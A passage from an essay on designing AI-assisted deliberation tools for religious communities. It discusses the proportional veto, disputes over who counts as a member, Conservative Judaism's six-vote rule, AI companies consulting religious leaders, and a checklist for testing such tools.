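For a single group statement, Chooi and colleagues recommend a guarantee that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981, called the *proportional veto core*. It gives every coalition of members the power to block some statements, in proportion to its size:

*A coalition with share t of the roster blocks a statement if all its members prefer the same set of statements to it, and that set contains more than 1 − t of all the possible statements.*

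The core consists of the statements that no coalition can block. A coalition of 60 per cent can block a statement if its members agree that more than 40 per cent of the possibilities are better. One person in a roster of 100 can block a statement only if she prefers more than 99 per cent of the possibilities to it, so she can rule out only the statements she likes least.

A simple procedure finds a statement in the core. With 100 members and 101 candidates, each member in turn strikes out the remaining candidate they like least, and the one left is the group statement. No coalition can block it. In a coalition of 40, for example, each member struck out a candidate they liked less than the group statement. The set of candidates that all 40 prefer to the group statement therefore can't include any of those 40 candidates or the group statement itself. That leaves at most 60 of the 101 candidates,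 or 59.4 per cent, and the coalition needs more than 60 per cent to block.

Unlike the Schulze method, this procedure protects the 40 members even when the other 60 agree about everything. But it protects them only from the statements they dislike most. The group statement may still be one that the traditionalists wrote and the reformers merely tolerate.

### One dispute, three rosters

A model has produced a large set of candidate statements for the earlier roster of 60 traditionalists, 25 reformers and 15 branch members. One is that only men may issue rulings. The reformers and the branch members prefer the same 65 per cent of the candidates to that statement.

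Together they make up 40 per cent of the roster, so they need to agree on more than 60 per cent of the candidates to block the statement. They agree on 65 per cent, so they block it.

If the officials decide that the branch has left the tradition and remove it from the roster, the reformers are 25 of the remaining 85 members, or 29.4 per cent. To block the statement, they must now prefer more than 70.6 per cent of the candidates to it. They still prefer only 65 per cent, so they can no longer block it. They would have to persuade five traditionalists to join them, because a coalition that prefers 65 per cent of the candidates can block the statement only if it makes up more than 35 per cent of the roster.

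The reformers lost their protection because the officials excluded other people who agreed with them. The reformers themselves were still on the roster and held the same views, and the rule hadn't changed.

Adding people can have the same effect. Suppose the branch stays and 50 emigrants who don't share the reformers' views on this question join, bringing the roster to 150. The reformers and the branch together then fall to 26.7 per cent of the roster. Justified representation no longer protects the reformers either, because with five statements the threshold rises from 20 people to 30, and there are only 25 reformers. The table assumes that only the 25 reformers approve their statement about women.

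| Roster | Coalition's share | Must prefer more than | Blocks the statement? | Threshold *n*/*k* for five statements | Do 25 reformers reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups (100) | 40% | 60% | Yes | 20 | Yes |
| Without the branch (85) | 29.4% | 70.6% | No | 17 | Yes |
| With 50 emigrants (150) | 26.7% | 73.3% | No | 30 | No |

The second row shows that the same exclusion can help a minority under one guarantee and hurt it under the other. Without the branch, the reformers are a larger share of a smaller roster, so they have a stronger claim to one of five statements. But they have also lost the allies they needed to block a single statement.

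The emigrants' opinions matter as much as their number. If 13 of the 50 emigrants share the coalition's preferences, the coalition has 53 members out of 150 and can block the statement again. If five emigrants approve the reformers' statement about women, its supporters reach the threshold of 30. The designer could also lower the threshold to 25 by choosing six statements instead of five, so even a small decision about the report's length determines whether the reformers have a guarantee.

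### The model that writes the candidates

The veto also depends on what counts as a possible statement. In principle there are infinitely many, so Chooi and colleagues weight them by how often a chosen source, usually a language model, would produce them. Suppose a different model produced more traditionalist statements, and the reformers and the branch preferred only 55 per cent of all its statements to the one about men. Their 40 per cent of the roster would no longer be enough to block the statement about men, even though the roster was complete.

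Whether a minority can block an insult also depends on how often the model writes one. A minority of 10 per cent can block a statement if it prefers 90 per cent of the candidates to it. If the model insults the minority 1 per cent of the time and otherwise writes neutral statements, the minority prefers 99 per cent of the candidates to the insults and can block them. If the model writes insults a fifth of the time, the minority prefers only the 80 per cent that are neutral and can't be sure of blocking the insults.

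The members therefore have to accept the source of the candidates as fair. Chooi and colleagues suggest, among other options, picking a member of the roster at random and having the model write from that person's point of view. This sensibly keeps the model's own leanings from filling the list, but it means the roster affects the candidates too. If officials remove the branch, they also remove the candidates the model would have written from its point of view. The reformers probably liked many of those, so the share of candidates they prefer to the statement about men would probably fall below 65 per cent.

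The number of candidates also matters. Chooi and colleagues measure how far a statement misses the core by how much a coalition exceeds the size it needs to block the statement. In the example with all three groups, the coalition needs 60 per cent and has 65, so the statement misses by at least five percentage points. By their formula, a tool needs about 60 random candidates to be 95 per cent sure that at least one misses by no more than five points, whatever the members' preferences. With 16 candidates, it can be that sure only that at least one misses by no more than about 17 points. Identifying which candidate that is takes many more.

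They also tested several methods on simulated Americans. AI models wrote 100 statements on each of six topics and ranked them on behalf of 100 invented people, but each method used only 20 people and 20 statements. On abortion, a veto rule chose statements that missed the core by less than 0.1 points on average. The Schulze method, which is majoritarian, missed by 1.1 points, and a random choice missed by 6.1. In these tests, then, the Schulze method did much better than its critics' worst cases might suggest.

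The results were very different when the team asked a language model to write a new statement from the 20 it had seen. With a mixed roster, the model missed by only 0.6 points on abortion. With a roster of conservatives, it missed by 23 points, which was worse than choosing one of the existing statements at random. Describing the 20 people to the model reduced the miss to about 11 points, while the veto rule's miss stayed close to zero. Abortion was the extreme case; on the other five topics, the model with the conservative roster did better than a random choice but worse than with the mixed roster.

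AI generated both the participants and their opinions, so the exact figures may not hold for real groups. But the team's explanation is plausible. Developers train models to suit the general public, and a roster of conservatives differs from the general public. So does a bishops' conference or a congress of women scholars. In this test the model failed the only faction present, which would count as dominant by any definition.

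A veto rule would have protected those conservatives from the model's statement, because they were on the roster and could reject it. It doesn't protect people who aren't on the roster, because they can't help a coalition reach *n*/*k*. A drafting team could run the rule with and without the branch to see whether leaving it out changes the result. A council that runs it only without the branch can truthfully report that it gave every minority on the roster a proportional veto, even though the reformers could have blocked the statement if the branch had been included.

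## How can designers avoid picking winners in an internal dispute?

"Not picking winners" can mean three things, which the philosopher John Rawls distinguished in 1988 when he asked whether a state can be neutral between religions. A designer's *aims* are neutral if she doesn't choose any feature of the tool in order to help one side. Her *procedure* is neutral if she can defend its rules without assuming that either side is right, and applies them to everyone alike. The tool's *effects* are neutral if it leaves neither side stronger than it would otherwise have been. So if a council drops a breakaway branch from the roster and then applies a fair veto rule, the council may sincerely believe that it has favoured nobody, while the branch will disagree, and both may have a point because they may mean different kinds of neutrality.

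Rawls gave up on neutral effects because any state's institutions influence which ways of life attract followers. When the roster is disputed, designers also lack a clear baseline for judging a tool's effects. If the baseline is life before the tool, the dominant faction keeps every advantage it already had, and a tool would count as biased for letting excluded women speak. The baseline could instead be the result that the correct roster would have produced, but the two sides will disagree about which roster that is.

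Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, go further, arguing that a group has no collective will apart from the procedures people use to find it. On their view, a poll and an AI summary can each give a reasonable picture, but there is no independent collective will to check them against. That seems too strong for easy cases, since any sensible procedure will show it if 95 people in 100 reject a rule. It is much more plausible for close ones. In the earlier example, the reformers could block a statement only if the branch was on the roster, and the designer has to either include the branch or leave it out.

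A designer who aims to be neutral can't choose a roster for the result it will probably give. She can test herself by imagining that the sides have changed places. If she counts emigrants because the ruling will bind them, she should still want to count them when they turn out to oppose the reform she likes. But other people can't see her aims, and she may be fooling herself, so members have better reason to trust a procedure they can inspect. She therefore has to fix the rules before contributions arrive and grant neither side an exception she would refuse the other.

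Five designs try to meet these conditions.

### A body within the tradition chooses the roster

A synod's secretariat, or the board of a legal forum, could decide who takes part and publish the list with its reasons. The designer would supply the software but have no say in who is chosen. Members who dislike the list would then know whom to complain to, and nobody could accuse the designer of deciding who belongs to the tradition.

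This design favours whoever controls the body. The best evidence comes from development aid, where governments and donors have spent billions of dollars to get villagers to run their own projects. *Localizing Development* (Mansuri and Rao, 2012) reviews the results for the World Bank. It distinguishes organic participation, which activists start, from induced participation, which a government or donor organises. The people who took part tended to be richer, better educated, better connected and male. *How can participatory development be improved*, Mansuri and Rao's summary of the review, reports widespread elite capture, meaning that powerful local people took over the decisions or the benefits. Mansuri and Rao also found no clear evidence that the communities' capacity to organise lasted.

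A village committee hands out money, which is a bigger temptation than a seat in a consultation. But a consultation about who may issue rulings or grant divorces concerns the officials' own powers, so they have plenty of reason to control it. The Bangkok assembly was induced participation, since it answered a request from Rome. KUPI's congress of women scholars was closer to organic participation, but its organisers also picked their participants, so organic participation isn't necessarily open.

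Publishing the roster makes capture easier to see but doesn't prevent it. Splitting the appointments would probably do more. Officials might fill a third of the places, lay associations and women's groups might elect another third, and the organisers might draw the rest by lot. Someone would still have to compile the list of members for the lottery and decide which associations qualify. The main drawback is that a branch that rejects the convening body will reject its roster too.

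### The tool compares several rosters

A drafting team can also leave open the question of who counts as a member. It collects contributions from everyone with a plausible claim to belong, labels them, runs the same analysis with several different membership lists, and reports which findings change.

Some findings stay the same no matter who counts as a member. Suppose 200 undisputed members back a proposal by 130 to 70, and members disagree about whether 50 emigrants belong. If every emigrant opposed the proposal, it would still win by 130 to 120, so nobody has to settle whether they belong. The team would know this even if the emigrants boycotted the exercise. If the undisputed members had split 110 to 90, the team should report that the emigrants could have reversed the result.

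Revel and Pénigaud recommend a broadly similar approach, in which designers state their choices openly so that people can contest them, and readers treat the output as a compass rather than a binding decision. The design favours people whose membership is in dispute, because everyone can see when leaving them out changes the answer, and officials whose majority depends on an exclusion will like it least for the same reason.

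Comparing results under different rosters has several drawbacks. Six disputed groups give 2⁶ = 64 possible rosters, and ten give 1,024. A program can run them all, but few members would read the results, and whoever picks three to publish has some power over the outcome. Reporting that a finding holds under 48 of the 64 would wrongly suggest that all 64 are equally reasonable. Language models can also write different summaries of the same text, so the team has to run each roster several times to separate the roster's effect from chance.

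Comparing rosters can also expose people's views. If 62 of 100 people support a reform, and 60 of 97 support it once the team removes three converts, anyone can subtract and learn that two of the three converts support it. That could seriously harm a convert who fears a hostile rabbinical court, so the team shouldn't publish comparisons between rosters that differ by only a few people. A faction could also use a table of results by roster to see exactly whom it would need to exclude next time, and that risk seems hard to remove.

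### Each branch gets its own statement

Designers can run the tool separately on each branch's contributions and print the resulting statements side by side. This prevents the model from turning a real disagreement into a vague sentence that both sides dislike. The design favours small branches and the leaders of every branch. Its main drawback, as with the Anglicans, is that it treats the branches as divided, which they may deny.

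The design works best where the parties already accept that they are separate. Lutherans and Catholics did something like it without AI in their 1999 *Joint Declaration on the Doctrine of Justification*. On each disputed point, the declaration first states what both sides confess together, and then each side explains its own emphasis. Neither side claimed to speak for the other. Gafcon and Canterbury, by contrast, would disagree even about how to label the two sides.

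Separate statements also make it harder to see where the branches agree. The team can show some of this agreement by sending every sentence to every branch and listing the ones they all endorse. This requires no new drafting, but the strictest branch can keep any sentence off the list.

### Majority and minority opinions both become official

Conservative Judaism's law committee, which allowed driving to synagogue in 1950, has long approved opinions that contradict each other. *Committee on Jewish Law and Standards*, a page on the website of the Rabbinical Assembly, the movement's association of rabbis, gives the current rules. The committee has 25 voting rabbis, plus five lay representatives and a cantor who don't vote. A rabbi sends in a question, and members write legal opinions on it. Any opinion with at least six votes becomes an official position of the movement, even if the other 19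 members are against it. Members may attach dissents, which have no official status. Local rabbis consider the approved opinions and decide for their own congregations.

Tucker (1993) set out the philosophy behind the six-vote rule in *A Principled Defense of the Current Structure and Status of the CJLS*. He argued that nobody has had direct access to God's answer since the age of the prophets. In his view, a majority vote is therefore the best available approximation to a truth that God left open, and dissent is part of the search for it. He concluded that the committee should not rank its approved opinions by their votes. He also borrowed an argument from the legal scholar Robert Cover, who defended the overlapping courts of the United States. Cover argued that having many courts makes it more likely that one will try a new idea and less likely that the whole country will adopt it at once.

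Keeping a minority opinion on record doesn't necessarily help the minority. The Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from about 200 CE, gives two reasons for recording rejected opinions. One is that a later court may wish to rely on them. The other is that if somebody cites one as tradition, others can point out that it was rejected.

The protection also depends on who can change the threshold. The Forward's *Gay Issues Roil Rabbis In Advance Of Parley* describes how the assembly's executive council raised it in 2005. An opinion would need 20 votes instead of six if a majority of the committee classed it as a *takanah*, an amendment to Jewish law rather than an interpretation of it. The assembly's president, Perry Rank, explained that overturning a committee decision already took 20 votes, so overturning a Torah rule should take at least as many. Elliot Dorff, the committee's vice-chair,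 replied that the older 20-vote rule existed to protect minorities. If six members can approve an opinion, the others should be able to repeal it only when five or fewer still support it. The new rule instead let 13 members take away the power of six to approve an opinion.

In March 2006 the committee used this power on an opinion that would have lifted the ban on homosexual sex. Tucker, one of its authors, objected to the classification. The committee also postponed its final vote to December. By then five members' terms would have ended, and The Forward reported that four of the five were expected to vote for reform.

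JTA's *What the Conservative rulings on homosexuality really mean* reports the result. The committee approved three conflicting opinions. Dorff and two colleagues permitted gay clergy and commitment ceremonies but kept the biblical ban on intercourse between men. Joel Roth's opinion barred both the clergy and the ceremonies. Each had the support of a majority, so at least one rabbi must have voted for both. The third, by Leonard Levy, called for therapy to change gay people's orientation, and it passed with exactly six votes. Two papers that would have removed every barrier had the support of seven members and failed, because the committee had classed them as takanot. (JTA gives the threshold for a takanah as an absolute majority, not 20, but they would have failed either way.)

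A procedure can apply to everyone and still make one side's task much harder. Six votes were enough for Levy's paper, which recommended a treatment that major medical bodies reject, while seven were too few for full acceptance of a paper held to the higher bar. Defenders of that bar can reasonably say that many organisations demand more votes to amend a constitution than to apply it.

The six-vote rule favours rabbis in the committee's minority and gives local rabbis a choice. It does less for lay people, since a gay couple could have a ceremony after the vote only if their own rabbi accepted Dorff's opinion. A deliberation aid could copy the rule by publishing any statement that a quarter of the roster endorses, but its designer should also decide who may change that threshold, and when.

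### The tool maps the arguments and writes no statement

The last design replaces the group statement with a map of the debate. The tool sorts contributions into questions, positions, reasons, objections and sources, and links each item to the people or texts it came from. A map of NU's 2010 debate on female circumcision would connect Fatayat's position to the claim that a saying of the Prophet was unreliable, to the scholars who doubted the saying, and then to the other side's answer. A separate line would lead to the doctor's evidence about infection. Members could see that they disagreed both about whether the saying was reliable and about whether medical evidence should count.

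Maps can also record the conditions people attach to their views, which summaries tend to leave out. For *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This*, Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 users of the social networks Mastodon and Bluesky about seven possible uses of generative AI there. Participants accepted some uses and rejected others, depending on the technology, how a network introduced it and what it was for, although public debate had divided users into supporters and opponents of AI. A Muslim might likewise accept a brain implant that treats paralysis but reject one that improves an exam result, so a count of votes for and against implants would misrepresent her view.

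Of the five designs, this one depends least on the roster. An argument appears once on the map whether one person makes it or a thousand do, so leaving a group out does little damage if somebody else makes the same case. The designer can also add arguments from the excluded group's published work. This design favours small groups with good arguments and people who know the sources, but it disadvantages large groups whose main argument is their size. If 10,000 wives report that a marriage law has ruined their lives, the map may show their reports as a single reason.

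A designer could go back to showing how many people hold each view. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, describe deliberation platforms that display the spread of opinion and limit how often each person comments so that a few can't dominate. But percentages depend on who is on the roster, so showing them reopens the dispute over who counts as a member.

A council that receives only a map has no text to vote on, so either the existing rule stays in force or officials write their own summary. Someone also has to word the main question and decide what counts as a source. KUPI accepts women's experience as a source, but if the team drew the map from classical law books alone, it would leave that experience out.

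### When a company convenes

AI companies have begun inviting religious thinkers to meetings. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, held a series of them in 2026 to get advice on Claude's character, not to build a deliberation aid for any tradition. But members of many traditions ask Claude moral questions, so they have an interest in whom the company consults.

Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (19 May 2026) mentions people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups but doesn't name them. The company wrote that it did not want to align its models with any one tradition, and that the talks might inform Claude's constitution. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports that one participant received an email and another heard through a friend of a friend after the company asked for names. Later meetings went beyond Christian thinkers to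 include Jews, Hindus, Sikhs and Mormons.

In September, Elizabeth Dias of The New York Times published a fuller account based on interviews with 20 people who had been involved. According to her report, reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune as *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), many had to sign agreements not to reveal unpublished research, and the company insisted on confidentiality for key parts of many conversations. The company also wanted to raise the possibility that AI might be conscious. Whoever convenes a meeting chooses its questions as well as its guests, and some of these guests had come to hear about new technology but found themselves discussing whether Claude had moral standing.

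Scholars have criticised such consultations on different grounds. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, told Scientific American that it may make more sense to judge companies' actions and business incentives than to ask whether they are sincere. The anthropologist Webb Keane objects to extracting moral principles from religion at all. In Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026), he argues that this treats religion as a rule book, which suits scriptural faiths such as Judaism, Christianity and Islam but distorts those that don't see themselves mainly as systems of ethics. Business Report (2026) noted that some Christian guests at first wondered whether the company was looking for political allies.

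Participants have also defended the meetings. Brian Patrick Green, who works on technology ethics at Santa Clara University, thought the company was sincere, and the Notre Dame philosopher Meghan Sullivan was impressed by how seriously its staff engaged with religion. Their accounts deserve weight because they attended, but a sincere company can still hear mostly from people its contacts happen to know.

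*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for such exercises. At level 0 an organisation decides alone, and at level 5 a democratic system controls even the rules about when and how people decide. At level 1 the participants only inform the organisation, which picks the question and interprets the answers. Anthropic's meetings reach level 1 at most. That is fine as long as nobody presents the meetings as a tradition's consent. An Orthodox rabbi can tell a company what he thinks, but he has no mandate to agree to anything on behalf of Orthodox Jews.

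Some privacy is reasonable, because people often speak more freely when the media are absent. Pho (2026) reports in *Closed-door meetings and chatbot sermons* that San Francisco clergy kept the media out when they met to discuss AI on 29 October 2026. A convener can keep remarks private and still publish a list of the groups it invited, so that members can see who is missing.

If an outside body convenes the deliberation, the company no longer chooses who attends. The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, based in Geneva, organised the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable, which brought Anthropic and OpenAI together with religious leaders in New York in spring 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) reported that advocates of AI regulation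 were still sceptical. An interfaith body also still has to decide which Anglican to invite. For a deliberation aid, it is probably better for the company to supply the software and a body within the tradition to send the invitations, under a contract that stops either from secretly changing the list of participants.

### Objections from officials and reformers

A bishop could say that most of these designs take the dissenters' side by treating them as his equals. If a rejected opinion appears next to the Church's teaching, readers may think a settled question is open. Joel Roth resigned from the law committee over this in 2006, along with three colleagues, although it had just approved his own opinion. He thought Dorff's paper lay outside legitimate legal reasoning and, according to Religion News Service, thought the same of the two permissive papers that failed. He could accept disagreement,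 but he objected to the committee certifying the permissive side as Jewish law.

Labels solve part of the problem. A team can mark one text as the bishops' teaching and another as the view of 40 lay respondents, so that printing both doesn't suggest they have equal authority. Some officials will still think the second text shouldn't be printed at all, and no design that records dissent can satisfy them.

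Reformers can object that deferring to officials also takes a side. Officials usually choose the convening body, decide which text is labeled "official", and set the threshold for approval. In 2006 the most permissive papers faced a new threshold, a vote on classification, and a nine-month delay, none of which required anyone to refute the papers' legal arguments.

Both objections are correct about effects, but recording too little dissent is harder to repair than recording too much. Officials can answer excess dissent through their offices, votes and publications, while dissenters whom the tool leaves out may have no other way into the record. This is another reason to collect views more widely than a tradition's own rule requires. An official who thinks that confusion about doctrine endangers souls will weigh the mistakes differently. A designer who collects widely should admit that she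 has judged which mistake is worse, and shouldn't advertise the tool as neutral.

### Checks before use

Ovadya and colleagues write that a good process needs, among other things, to represent the relevant population, withstand manipulation and make sense to people who weren't there. A designer can test for much of this with invented contributions before members submit their own.

1. Write down who invites people, who pays, who can change the rules and what will happen to the result, and publish this with a date. If the commissioning body won't let anyone see the roster, turn the job down.
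2. Swap the sides. Write trial contributions from 60 traditionalists and 40 reformers, then from 60 reformers and 40 traditionalists, matched for length and quality. If the tool gives the 40 reformers less room than the 40 traditionalists, the model or its instructions lean one way.
3. Plant a minority view in 5 per cent of the trial contributions and see whether it survives. A few successes prove little. If the view appears in all of 20 summaries, the true rate of loss could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. It takes 59 successes in a row to bring that below 5 per cent.
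4. Run the trial with each disputed group in and out. If the findings swing on a handful of people, agree how to report that before anyone knows which way the real people lean.
5. Ask members of every faction, including people the roster leaves out, whether the tool's version of their case is one they would sign.
6. Try to cheat. Flood the trial with near-copies from one faction, and try to work out from the published tables what a single convert said.
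7. Give people who are left out somewhere to appeal, and let someone other than the body that excluded them hear the case. Set the deadline early enough for a successful appeal to put them on the roster before the tool runs.
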